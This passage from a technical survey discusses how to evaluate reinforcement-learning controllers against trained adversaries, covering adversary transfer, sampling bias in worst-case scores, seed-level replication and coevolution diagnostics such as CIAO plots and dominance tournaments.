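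Balduzzi and colleagues' 2019 analysis did not cover games in which the players have different roles, such as predator and prey. In *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021), Vadori, Savani and colleagues extended the split into transitive and cyclic parts to all two-player games. Their transitive part is the row mean plus the column mean minus the overall mean, which equals m + rᵢ + cⱼ, and the cyclic part is the rest. If the cyclic part is 0, the same controller is best against every adversary, and the same adversary is most harmful to every controller.

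Another approach is to make the game symmetric. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) does this for board games by having each program play both sides. Here, each training run would be a team, and each team's controller would play the other team's adversary. If the controllers' rows are (80, 40) and (60, 20), team 1's controller scores 40 and team 2's scores 60. Team 1 loses by 20 points even though its controller is better, because its adversary is weaker by a larger margin. If the rows are (80, 20) and (20, 80), the teams tie at 20 each, which doesn't show that both controllers do far better against their own adversaries. A robustness test should therefore score controllers and adversaries separately.

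The spinning top in the title describes how common cycles are at each level of skill. In the nine games that Czarnecki and colleagues studied, cycles were most common among players of medium strength and became rarer towards the top. If robust control had this shape, specialisation would matter less as controllers and adversaries improved, and averages would become a better guide. Vinitsky and colleagues raised this question about their simulated robots but did not answer it. Some games, such as Colonel Blotto, do not have this shape. In Colonel Blotto, players divide a budget among several contests, and the best players still need a wide mixture of strategies.

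### What it means to call an adversary robust

Quick and colleagues call the column average in their wind-farm study a measure of "the robustness of adversaries". A controller's robustness usually means its worst-case score. The equivalent for an adversary is the highest score any controller achieves against it, which is the maximum of its column. By that standard, a fixed adversary is rarely robust, because a controller can train specifically to beat it, as with any fixed wind in the crosswind game.

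The average and the worst case can rank adversaries differently. Suppose three controllers each score 100 without an adversary. A general adversary reduces all three to 60, while a specialised adversary reduces controller 1 to 5 and the others to 95. The column means are 60 and 65, so the general adversary looks slightly stronger. If seven more controllers also score 60 against the general adversary and 95 against the specialised one, the specialised adversary's mean rises to 86. It then looks weak, although it still cuts controller 1's row minimum from 60 to 5. A tester who saves computation by dropping the adversaries with the highest column means would drop this one first.

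An adversary may also have a low column mean because it creates situations that no controller could handle. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a driving simulator where the adversary controls another vehicle. A crash counts against the tested planner, the program that chooses the car's path, only if a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. In the main test, 88.7% of crashes met this condition. When the researchers froze the adversary and replaced the planner with each of two others, the shares were 87.8% and 86.0%. Most crashes were therefore still avoidable, but these percentages do not show whether the adversary caused as many. In tasks without a model driver, a conventional controller can be used to show that a situation was not impossible, provided it copes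 with the adversary.

### How well adversaries transfer

An adversary transfers if it harms a controller other than the one it was built to attack. Recent results in control range from almost no transfer to transfer with almost no loss of effect.

For each of four driving planners, *Off the Rails* (2026) computed one pattern of changes to the camera image that did as much damage as possible, then added that pattern to every frame seen by the other three. Across the 12 combinations, the patterns had almost no effect on planners of a different design and some effect on planners from the same family.

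*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) found much stronger transfer between independently trained controllers for the same task. The attacker uses recordings of a controller to work out how to falsify its readings and cause safety violations. Attacks built from another controller's recordings worked about as well as attacks built from the target's own, with a median safety-cost ratio of 1.03 over 11 pairs of controllers and 33 comparisons. But attacks built from the target's own recordings did more harm than random disturbances of the same size in only 19 of the 33 comparisons. A ratio close to 1 is weaker evidence of transfer if many of the attacks were weak.

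Transfer can also depend on the controller that the attack was built for. *ARB4WM* (2026) tested agents that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to choose actions. Each attack made small changes to what the agents observed as they moved a simulated arm to a target. Harm was 1 minus the average score over six attack strengths, with scores given as a fraction of the maximum. Attacks built on one agent averaged 0.76 to 0.77 on the other three, while attacks built on another averaged 0.55 to 0.56, so the first agent produced more general adversaries. These figures include a setting with no attack and use the maximum score as their baseline, so they also count points the target would have lost without an attack.

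The task also matters. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) took attacks built for one imitation-learned robot policy and tried them on policies trained with other algorithms. On the simplest task, lifting an object, the transferred attacks reduced performance only slightly, but the researchers still considered transfer a critical concern for real-world use. A tester therefore cannot assume that an adversary built for one controller will fairly test another. Even the attack settings may need to change, since Andam and colleagues found little overlap between the best settings against different defences.

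### Choosing adversaries for testing, training and security

The most useful adversary for testing one finished controller is one trained specifically against it, because any permitted adversary that causes a low score reveals a real weakness. Using general adversaries takes less work as a first check, and several controllers can be compared against the same ones. If a comparison includes specialised adversaries, every controller should face some that were trained against it. Otherwise the controller that adversaries trained against most will look the least robust.

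There is evidence that training against specialised adversaries helps. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) created dangerous traffic scenes for two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, then trained each planner further on its own scenes or on the other's, with three seeds for each combination. Both planners did better with their own scenes than with the other's, SparseDrive by 0.18 and DiffusionDrive by 0.56. Because both advantages were positive, some of the benefit came from matching the scenes to the planner. If one set of scenes had just been equally better for both planners, one advantage would have been negative and the other equally large and positive. The average advantage of 0.37 measures the benefit of matching. DiffusionDrive's advantage exceeds that average by 0.19, which suggests that its scenes were also somewhat better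 training material in general.

Specialisation can also cause problems in training. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu and colleagues warn that retraining a controller against one adversary can worsen its results against others. Replacing the adversary as the controller improves may reduce this risk. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) keeps updating the attacker to target the driving policy's current weaknesses. It also rewards the attacker with the negative of the policy's full reward, because an attacker that seeks only collisions can become too aggressive and make training unstable. Adding more adversaries is not always enough. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if every program has its own narrow flaw, rewarding the exploitation of such flaws can fill the population with specialists whose tricks work on only one opponent.

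A security assessment should match what the attacker can do. If the attacker has a copy of the controller, they can build an attack specifically for it, so the assessor should do the same. Without a copy, the attacker may have to build an attack against a similar controller and rely on it also working against the real one. Testing with such attacks is then realistic, but their failure gives little assurance if the attacker might later obtain the real controller.

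## Sampling error in worst-case scores

The lowest score in a controller's row can overstate or understate its robustness. It is too high if the row is missing a stronger adversary. It can also be too low, because each cell is an average over a limited number of episodes, and the lowest of many noisy averages tends to fall below the lowest true score. Adding adversaries brings the row minimum closer to the true worst case, but also makes it more likely that noise will produce a low score.

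### The lowest of many noisy averages

Suppose 20 adversaries are equally strong, and a controller's expected return against each of them is 50. Episode returns have a standard deviation of 10, and the tester runs 5 episodes per cell. Each cell's average then has a standard error of 10/√5, or 4.47. If these averages are normally distributed, the lowest of the 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors, or 8.4 points, below 50. The tester would typically report a worst case of about 41.6, although the true worst-case expected return is 50.

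The table shows this bias, in points, for other numbers of adversaries and episodes.

| Equally strong adversaries | 5 episodes per cell | 20 episodes per cell | 100 episodes per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bias. With 20 adversaries, reducing it to 1 point would take about 350 episodes per cell, or 7,000 in total.

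The bias is largest when the adversaries are equally strong. In the earlier example, controller A scored 90, 90, 90 and 10, and controller B scored 65, 65, 65 and 60. With a standard error of 4.47 per cell, A's measured minimum averages 10, because noise almost never brings a 90 down that far. B's averages 58.3 instead of 60, because any of its four cells may come out lowest. Noise therefore lowers the measured minimum most for controllers with even rows, which are often the more robust ones.

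Shared starting conditions reduce the bias, because a hard start lowers every cell in the row and doesn't affect which one is lowest. If the errors of any two cells have a correlation of 0.75, the bias for 20 adversaries and 5 episodes falls from 8.4 to 4.2 points.

*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) proves limits on this bias without assuming a normal distribution. The results are for the highest of M noisy scores, but they also hold for the lowest. Let V be the sum of the cells' error variances, here 20 × 20 = 400. If the errors are independent, the bias is at most √((M − 1)/(2M)) × √V, or 13.8 points in the example. If they may be positively correlated, the limit is (M − 1)/M × √V, or 19 points.

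Correlated errors raise the limit on the bias but usually lower the bias itself. Viakhirev and colleagues picked the most accurate of eight language-model configurations. The winner's reported accuracy was 3.1 percentage points too high when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and 18.9 points too high when each answered 8 questions of its own. Of this roughly sixfold increase, having fewer questions explains a factor of about 2.8 (√8), and no longer sharing them explains most of the remaining factor of about 2.

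This bias was probably minor in the large attack search by Andam and colleagues, who ran 1,000 episodes per attack. On the walker, their method's lowest average return was 2,155, with a standard deviation of 1,463 between episodes, which gives a standard error of roughly 46. Even if all 2,328 adversaries had been equally strong, the lowest average would have been about 160 points too low, and the method led the next best by 531 points.

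### Rerunning the lowest cells

The tester can use fewer episodes by rerunning only the lowest cells, rather than adding episodes to every cell, and reporting only the new results. In the example with 20 adversaries, the first pass takes 100 episodes in total. Rerunning the five lowest cells with 100 new episodes each brings the total to 600. Each new average is unbiased because the new episodes had no influence on which cells the tester picked. Reporting only the lowest of the five new averages would reintroduce a bias of up to 1.2 points, which another batch of episodes for that cell would remove.

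Rerunning only the lowest-scoring cell can cause the opposite error, because that cell may not belong to the strongest adversary. Adversary 4 is the strongest against controller B, but with 5 episodes per cell, another adversary has the lowest measured score 41% of the time. Rerunning only the lowest cell therefore gives an average score of 62.1, 2.1 points above B's true minimum. Rerunning all four cells with 100 episodes each identifies adversary 4 almost every time.

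*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the same two-stage procedure a reasonable place to start when choosing training settings, but warns that a large second stage can produce a misleadingly narrow margin of error. The margin covers uncertainty in the chosen setting's score, but not the chance that another setting was better. Similarly, the margin for a rerun cell doesn't cover uncertainty about which adversary is strongest.

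### Adversaries missing from the sample

Running more episodes cannot reveal an adversary that nobody has trained. But if the adversaries are independent draws from one training procedure, the tester can calculate how likely further draws are to include a stronger one.

Suppose the tester freezes a controller and trains m adversaries against it, each with a random seed and settings drawn at random from the same ranges. If the tester trains one more in the same way, each of the m + 1 adversaries is equally likely to be the strongest. Ignoring ties, the chance that the controller does worse against the new adversary than against any earlier one is therefore 1/(m + 1). This is 25% after 3 adversaries, 4.8% after 20 and 1.7% after 59.

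The statistician Samuel Wilks developed a related result that gives a confidence level. A single draw misses the most damaging 5% of the adversaries that the procedure can produce with probability 0.95, and 59 independent draws all miss them with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If at least one draw falls in this group, at most 5% of the procedure's adversaries would push the controller below its lowest score so far. The tester can therefore be 95% confident of that limit after 59 draws. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the number of draws needed for other levels, including 299 to reduce the 5% to 1% at the same confidence.

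Both results follow from a formula given in *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026). The share of adversaries stronger than the strongest one seen follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and m, whatever the distribution of scores. This share has a mean of 1/(m + 1) and exceeds 5% with probability 0.95ᵐ. Andam and colleagues needed 36 CPU-minutes per adversary. At that rate, 59 adversaries would take about 35 CPU-hours, and 299 would take about 180 CPU-hours.

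The result limits how common stronger adversaries are but not how much damage they do. A robot that falls over against 3% of adversaries could still get through 59 draws without falling. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) makes this objection to the 59-draw rule in engineering. In its simulation of 1,000 sets of 59 draws, 234 sets contained a more extreme value than the set used for reference. Before a tester sees any results, a second set of 59 has an even chance of producing a lower minimum than the first.

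The draws must also be independent. Ten checkpoints from one adversary's training may count for little more than one draw, and a grid search chooses its settings systematically, not at random. Random search suits this calculation better, even if its attacks are slightly weaker.

Most importantly, the calculation applies only to the procedure that produced the draws, and an attacker may search differently. On the walker, none of 600 SA-RL adversaries reduced PA-ATLA's return below 4,701. If they had been random draws, a tester could have been 95% confident that at most 0.5% of SA-RL adversaries would do more damage. But Robust Sarsa, which searches differently, reduced the return to 1,624.

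*Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) applies the same reasoning to uncertain quantities in control systems. With 1,483 random draws, an engineer can be 99.5% confident that at least 99.5% of cases lie between the lowest and highest values seen. The assumption of random draws is easier to defend for manufacturing variation than for an attacker who looks for a weakness.

### Selection and held-out adversaries

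Testers often use a matrix to choose the best controller, then report that controller's scores from the same matrix. Part of the chosen controller's apparent advantage is then due to noise. Suppose ten equally good controllers each face 20 equally strong adversaries, with 5 episodes per cell and independent errors. A typical row minimum is 8.4 points too low, but the highest of the ten minimums is only 5.1 points too low on average. The winner therefore appears 3.3 points better than a typical controller, an advantage that new episodes would remove.

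Testing on new episodes does not help if the controller with the best worst-case score happens to suit the adversaries in the matrix. Suppose a controller normally scores 80, but each adversary has a 10% chance of exploiting a flaw that reduces its score to 20. Against ten adversaries, the controller has a 35% chance of avoiding any low score. Among ten such controllers, at least one will almost certainly have a minimum of 80. But against ten new adversaries, that controller has a 65% chance of at least one low score, and its minimum averages 41.

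The remedy is to divide the adversaries into a selection group and a held-out group before looking at any scores. The tester uses the selection group to choose the controller, then reports its scores against the held-out group, which nobody has used to train or select it. All saved versions of one adversary should go into the same group, because a near copy of a selection adversary isn't a new test. Each group should also include every kind of attack. Adversaries trained against the controller after it was selected are automatically held out.

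If Andam and colleagues had chosen their final controllers using a separate sample of attacks, their reported scores would not have had this bias.

A held-out group stops being held out once its results influence further training. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes a procedure that accounts for this. When a test finds conditions in which a robot controller fails, the procedure adds them to the training set, improves the controller and restarts the test from scratch. The statistical guarantee applies only to the final controller that passes. Repeated attempts still carry a risk. If a test passes an unsafe controller 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe controllers passes is about 40%.

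### Training runs as the unit of replication

As in the *MAESTRO* tournaments, the uncertainty of a claim about a training method depends mainly on the number of seeds, not episodes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends counting replications at the level where the experiment independently redraws its conditions, which in simulation studies is usually the seed.

Suppose returns vary with a standard deviation of 300 between training runs and 400 between episodes of the same controller. With three runs and 1,000 episodes each, the standard error of the method's mean is

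√(300²/3 + 400²/3,000) ≈ 173.

Treating all 3,000 episodes as independent would give a standard error of about 9, which is 19 times too small. Ten runs of 20 episodes each would reduce the true standard error to 99 with far fewer test episodes. Andam and colleagues used only three training seeds per method, so their ranking of methods is less certain than their scores for individual controllers.

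*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with 20 seeds for each of eight simulated tasks, shows that a few runs can give unreliable results. On average, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones.

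Small improvements take many more runs to confirm. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference between two methods, each method needs about 16σ²/Δ² seeds for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, for its own training runs, confirming a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per method and confirming 2 points takes about a hundred.

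A cross-play matrix can hide how few runs it contains. A 10-by-10 matrix has 100 cells, but an unusually good controller raises all ten cells in its row, and an unusually weak adversary raises all ten in its column. Suppose the row effects and column effects each have a standard deviation of 300, and the remainders, including episode noise, have one of 100. The standard error of the overall mean is then

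√(300²/10 + 300²/10 + 100²/100) ≈ 135.

Treating the cells as 100 independent results would give 44.

### Resampling by run

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. For a matrix, it should draw complete training runs:

1. From n training runs, draw n at random, allowing the same run to appear more than once.
2. Build a new matrix from the rows and columns that belong to these runs.
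3. Recalculate the result of interest, such as the difference between two methods' means.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the controllers and adversaries come from separate training runs, the tester should draw rows and columns independently. If each run supplies both a controller and an adversary, each draw should select a run's row and column together. If the tester draws the same run twice, some off-diagonal cells will pair its controller with its own training partner, and the tester should leave those cells out of the off-diagonal mean.

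The bootstrap cannot account for missing adversaries. A resampled row never contains a score below the lowest one observed, so the interval for a row minimum cannot extend below that score. The 1/(m + 1) calculation is more useful for taking missing adversaries into account.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argued for resampling runs in reinforcement learning generally. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and scored each run by its average over 100 test episodes. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs. When the researchers drew small samples from their 100 runs, the results varied enough to change which algorithm looked better.

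They also found that some papers had reported maximum scores instead of scores at the end of training. When they evaluated the algorithm DER in the same way as CURL, which was supposedly better, DER scored far above CURL's published result. The same problem would arise if a tester compared the best saved stage of one controller with the last stage of another.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended three tools:

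- A stratified bootstrap resamples runs separately within each task and gives a confidence interval for the combined result.
- A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each possible threshold.
- The interquartile mean, applied here to runs instead of episodes, limits the influence of a few extreme scores.

In the researchers' tests, the bootstrap intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. A typical robustness test has less data, because ten runs on a single task give only ten scores, compared with 260 from ten runs on each of 26 games. They caution that the bootstrap is less useful for one task with few runs.

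Leaving out the lowest quarter can hide failed runs as well as failed episodes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes how DQN, a standard algorithm, occasionally produced a controller that always jumped off a cliff. On another task, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly, so ten runs had a 60% chance of including none of them. According to the paper, five runs are insufficient in almost all cases, and even 30 can be too few. If the behaviour of each controller matters, it recommends a tolerance interval, a range meant to contain a stated share of all future runs.

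A more recent example, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), uses 50 training seeds and resamples them 50,000 times. It compares methods by the differences between runs with the same seed, and estimates how often a new run would reach a certain stage of the task. Even when all 50 runs succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate extends down to 92.9%.

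### Finite-sample bounds in a Battleship study

*Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026) gives an explicit bound on sampling error for a test with a trained adversary. The task is the game Battleship, in which the controller tries to sink hidden ships in as few shots as possible. The adversary chooses the ship layout before the game begins. After training an adversary against a frozen controller, Ahuja measured how many more shots the controller needed against it than against uniformly random layouts.

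The bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. If a game lasts at most T shots, and the tester plays n₁ games against the adversary and n₂ against random layouts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the measured difference is at most

T√(ln(4/δ)/(2n₁)) + T√(ln(4/δ)/(2n₂)).

Ahuja used 50 games against the adversary and 100 against random layouts. With T = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 21 + 15 = 36 shots. The measured differences in the main experiment ranged from −2.15 to 3.19, too small for the bound to establish their signs. Confirming a difference of 3 shots with this bound would take about 9,700 games of each kind. Ahuja describes the bound as conservative and uses it only as a "worst-case sanity bound".

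The bound is wide because it allows for scores anywhere between 0 and 100 shots. In the same study, the scores of simple hand-written players had standard deviations of about 4 to 9 shots. If the trained controllers varied by similar amounts, an ordinary 95% margin would be 1.4 to 3.2 shots, so some of the larger differences could be real for those particular controllers and adversaries.

A claim about the training method has to account for variation between seeds. The experiment had three seeds with three successive adversaries each, and the average differences per seed were −0.68, 0.68 and 0.48 shots. Their mean is 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.7 to 2.0, so there is no clear evidence that the trained adversaries were harder than random layouts. Ahuja attributes the negative values to too little training. In a separate comparison, giving the adversary 200,000 training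 steps instead of 50,000 changed one result from −1.42 to 0.10, which is consistent with that explanation but is a change of only 1.5 shots in a single seed.

Three seeds were enough to detect a larger effect. Controllers trained only on random layouts needed 10.3 more shots when the ships were spread out, and training on a mixture of layouts reduced this gap to 3.1 shots. The gaps varied between seeds by only 0.5 and 1.2 shots, respectively.

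## What the matrix shows about progress during training

The diagonal of a matrix of generations closely resembles the usual training curve, which tracks the return the controller earns against its current adversary. The crosswind game shows why we can't safely conclude from a plateau in this curve that training has converged, meaning that neither side can improve further against the other.

### A flat diagonal without convergence

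In that game, the correction a and the wind w both lie between −1 and 1, and the score is −(a − w)². Suppose the controller and the adversary train in turns, starting with adversary 0, which sets w = 1. In round n, the controller learns the best response to adversary n − 1, and then the adversary learns the best response to controller n.

1. Controller 1 settles on a = 1, which scores 0 against the starting wind.
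2. Adversary 1 reverses the wind to w = −1, and the score falls to −4.
3. Controller 2 switches to a = −1 and gets back to 0.
4. Adversary 2 returns to w = 1, the score falls to −4 again, and round 3 repeats round 1.

| | Adversary 1 (w = −1) | Adversary 2 (w = 1) | Adversary 3 (w = −1) | Adversary 4 (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 (a = 1) | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Controller 2 (a = −1) | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
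| Controller 3 (a = 1) | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Controller 4 (a = −1) | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Constant choice a = 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Every diagonal cell is −4, so the training curve is flat, although the controller and the adversary both reverse in every round. The cell for controller n and adversary m is 0 if n − m is odd and −4 if it is even, which gives the full matrix a checkerboard pattern. A controller that always chose a = 0 would score −1 against every adversary. This kind of training never produces that controller, because against a wind of 1 or −1 another correction always scores higher.

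The height of the plateau depends on when the experimenter measures the score. In the same run, the score stays flat at −4 if measured after each of the adversary's turns, and at 0, the highest score in the game, if measured after each of the controller's turns. The experimenter could detect the cycle by measuring regret, because at the end of any round the controller could gain 4 points by switching to its best response.

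Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, describe the same loop in general terms. One side uses strategy A, which works against B. The other side switches from B to C, which works against A. The first side then switches to D, which works against C, and the other side goes back to B, which works against D. They call such cycles the most common outcome of earlier experiments with competing robots.

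### The Red Queen effect

The curve can also stay flat while both sides steadily improve. Suppose controller n scores 50 + 10(n − m) against adversary m. Each new controller then scores 10 points more than the last against any given adversary, and each new adversary lowers any given controller's score by another 10 points, so the diagonal stays at 50. This is called the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen introduced the comparison in 1973 to describe species that must keep adapting because their competitors, predators and prey do too.

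In Simione and Nolfi's experiments with simulated predator and prey robots, a predator scored more the sooner it caught the prey, and the prey's score was 1 minus the predator's. Scores between robots of the same generation stayed fairly stable over much of a run of 150,000 generations, even though both predators and prey improved. Predators from generation 10,000 scored about 0.1 against the final prey, while the final predators scored about 0.25. Prey from generation 10,000 scored about 0.4 against the final predators, while the final prey scored about 0.75.

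In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack state that two entries in a cross-play matrix are comparable only if they share a row or a column, which holds one side fixed. Reading down a column shows whether controllers have improved against one adversary, and reading along a row shows whether adversaries have become more harmful to one controller. The training curve follows the diagonal, where both sides change at once, so a rise could come from a better controller or a weaker adversary.

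### Plots against earlier opponents

Most methods for reading matrices of generations come from research on coevolution, in which two populations of programs compete and slightly altered copies of the best-scoring programs replace weaker ones. Reinforcement learning changes policies differently, but it also adapts each side to the other's current behaviour, so the same patterns can arise.

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed the "Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponent" (CIAO) plot, which can show progress that the Red Queen effect hides. After a run, the best individual of each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one. The plot shows each result as a shaded cell. In a matrix with controllers as rows, it corresponds to the cells on and below the diagonal.

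Cliff and Miller also drew the patterns they expected from steady progress and from cycling. If both sides keep improving, individuals beat their opponents' distant ancestors by more than they beat recent ones, and the shading changes smoothly with distance from the diagonal. In a regular cycle, an individual does well against opponents from some parts of the cycle and badly against others, so the shading forms bands parallel to the diagonal. The crosswind checkerboard has the narrowest possible bands, each one cell wide.

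Real plots rarely look like this. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, examined 22 published examples and found smooth progress in 8 and an almost uniform shade in 4. The other 10 showed a tartan, an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken the tartan as evidence of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock checked what produces it. They coevolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations in three different ways:

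- In the simplest version, each player had a fixed probability for each move, and mutations changed these probabilities gradually. The populations cycled about once every 40 generations, and the plot showed diagonal bands, which image processing made much clearer.
- In a more complex version, each player was a small machine that chose its next move according to the opponent's last one. Mutations tended either to change nothing or to change its play abruptly. The populations still cycled, but at irregular intervals, and the plot was a tartan.
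- The last version used the same machines but chose parents at random, regardless of score. The populations drifted without adapting to each other, and the plot was again a tartan.

The plot shows uniform blocks whenever strategies last for a while and then change suddenly, because a change on one side alters a whole row and a change on the other alters a whole column. For example, if both sides play rock from generation 50, and one switches to paper at generation 55 and the other to scissors at generation 60, the plot contains a uniform block of 5 by 10 generations.

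The blocks show when strategies changed and how they fared against each other, but not why they changed. Irregular cycles and random drift both produce blocks of uneven size. In an irregular cycle, the two sides repeatedly go through similar strategies in a similar order, but the time they spend on each varies. Under random drift, they may return to old strategies only by chance.

To tell the irregular cycle from drift, Cartlidge and Bullock recorded when the best player in one population mainly played rock and when the best player in the other mainly played paper. In the irregular cycle, paper always followed rock, although two of the eight paper phases began without a rock phase before them. Under drift, knowing one population's strategy did not help to predict the other's. A similar record for a robot would note which way each adversary pushes and which way each controller leans. If changes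 on one side regularly follow changes on the other, drift is an unlikely explanation.

The study presents only one representative run of each kind and does not measure the differences between the plots. After image processing, the irregular cycle had a diagonal band that the drift plot lacked, so a suitable statistic might distinguish the two. But a single tartan produced without any selection proves that the pattern alone is not evidence of cycling.

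The absence of bands also doesn't rule out a cycle. Cartlidge and Bullock expect irregular cycles to be more common, because the time needed to discover a counter-strategy varies. They did find fairly regular cycles in a simulation of three competing strains of bacteria, but all three strategies were present from the start, so none had to be discovered. A neural-network controller has to find each counter-strategy by trial and error, so its cycles are likely to be irregular.

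### Local, historical and global progress

Arguments about whether training has made progress often use the word in different senses. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, distinguished three kinds of progress, which apply to a controller as follows:

- Local progress is improvement against the current adversary. To measure it, compare the new controller with its predecessor in the column of that adversary.
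- Historical progress is improvement against adversaries from earlier generations. To measure it, compare controllers in the columns of those adversaries, which lie to the left of the diagonal.
- Global progress is improvement against all possible adversaries, here the whole adversary class. No matrix contains them all, so a tester has to estimate it, preferably with adversaries from other training runs. Adversaries from later generations of the same run give a weaker indication.

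The controllers in the crosswind cycle make only local progress. In each round after the first, the new controller scores 4 points more than its predecessor against the current adversary. These gains add up to 400 points after 100 such rounds, but controller 101 makes the same correction as controller 1.

Historical progress does not guarantee global progress either. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano studied whether arms races arise between predator and prey robots. As Miconi and Channon recount in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, some robots trained only against recent opponents, while others also trained against the best opponents of earlier generations. The second group became better at beating opponents from its own past, but in some circumstances it lost to the first group.

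A test can also easily measure the wrong side's progress. Simione and Nolfi tested for historical progress by checking whether robots did better against old opponents than against current ones. This compares cells within a row, so a better score against old opponents shows that the opponents have become harder for that robot. A controller that never changed would pass the test if its adversaries kept improving. Their conclusion still holds because they ran the test on both predators and prey, so each side's results are evidence that the other improved.

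Their test for global progress compares cells within a column, setting successive generations of robots against the opponents of generation 150,000. In five runs of ordinary coevolution, later robots did no better on the whole than their ancestors, and the test for historical progress showed none either. In five further runs, which used a method that discards changes that help only against the current opponents, predators were still making significant gains over earlier predators at generation 80,000, and prey over earlier prey at generation 120,000. Later gains may have been too small to detect with five runs per test.

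### Master tournaments

Playing every saved stage of one side against every saved stage of the other, including later ones, gives a full square matrix, which Nolfi and Floreano called a master tournament. It combines two CIAO plots, one for each side, joined along the diagonal. The half that a single CIAO plot lacks shows how a controller performs against adversaries that did not exist when it was training.

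The number of games grows with the square of the number of generations. Miconi and Channon therefore kept only every tenth generation of a 500-generation run, in which creatures built from jointed blocks competed to end up closer to a cube than their opponents. This reduced the table to 50 by 50 and the number of games by a factor of 100. The researchers argued that thinning the table loses only short-term detail and makes long-term trends easier to see.

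However, skipping generations can hide a cycle. If a tester keeps only every second generation of the crosswind cycle, the remaining controllers all choose a = 1 and the remaining adversaries all choose w = −1. Every cell is then −4, as it would be if both sides had stopped changing. Saving policies at uneven intervals, or occasionally saving a few consecutive generations, avoids this problem.

A master tournament still covers only one run. Miconi and Channon therefore took two runs, each with two populations, and compared their champions, the best individuals of each generation. They counted how many champions from the other three populations each champion could beat, out of a maximum of 150. In one population, the champions of generations 110, 280 to 300, 340 and 360 had all beaten every opponent in their own run's table. In the wider test, the champions of generations 340 and 360 came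 close to the maximum, but the others did much worse. Whole populations also ranked differently in the wider test. A population with several champions that had perfect records in their own run did worse across runs than a population from the other run that had no such champions.

Two runs are too few to show how often this happens. The equivalent test for a controller is to add columns for adversaries from other seeds to the matrix of generations. If late controllers outscore early ones against adversaries from their own run but not against the added ones, they have mostly learned to handle the adversaries from their own run.

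### Dominance tournaments

In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004) object to ranking strategies by how many opponents they beat. Suppose strategy A beats 499 of 500 opponents and strategy B beats 498. A master tournament ranks A higher, even if B always beats A. The objection applies to the count of wins and not to the full table, which still shows who beat whom.

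Their alternative is the dominance tournament:

1. The champion of the first generation is the first dominant strategy.
2. Each later champion plays all the dominant strategies so far.
3. If it beats every one of them, it becomes the next dominant strategy. Otherwise, it does not enter the list.

Stanley and Miikkulainen used this method in a game where two simulated robots collect food for energy and the one with more energy wins when they collide. One comparison took 288 games, two for each of 144 food arrangements, with the robots switching sides between the two. In 13 runs of 500 generations, the lists reached an average length of about 15.

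The method saves a lot of computation. Testing every pair of 500 champions would take 124,750 comparisons, or almost 36 million games. With a list of 15, the tournament needs at most about 7,500 comparisons, or about 2 million games.

The list is designed so that it cannot contain a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, rock may enter first and paper second, but scissors then fails because it loses to rock. The list stops at two strategies however long the players keep cycling. It would also stop if the players had converged, so one cannot tell from where the list ends why progress stopped. A long list does not prove general superiority either, because a strategy that never entered may still beat the latest one on it.

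The method needs adjusting for a controller and an adversary, because two controllers never play each other. Miconi and Channon mention a version for two populations, in which a new strategy must beat all the dominant strategies on the other side. A tester would also have to define a win, for example as a return above a safety threshold. Without such a threshold, the tester can still compare two controllers column by column to see whether one does at least as well as the other against every adversary.

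### Four ways of sustaining progress

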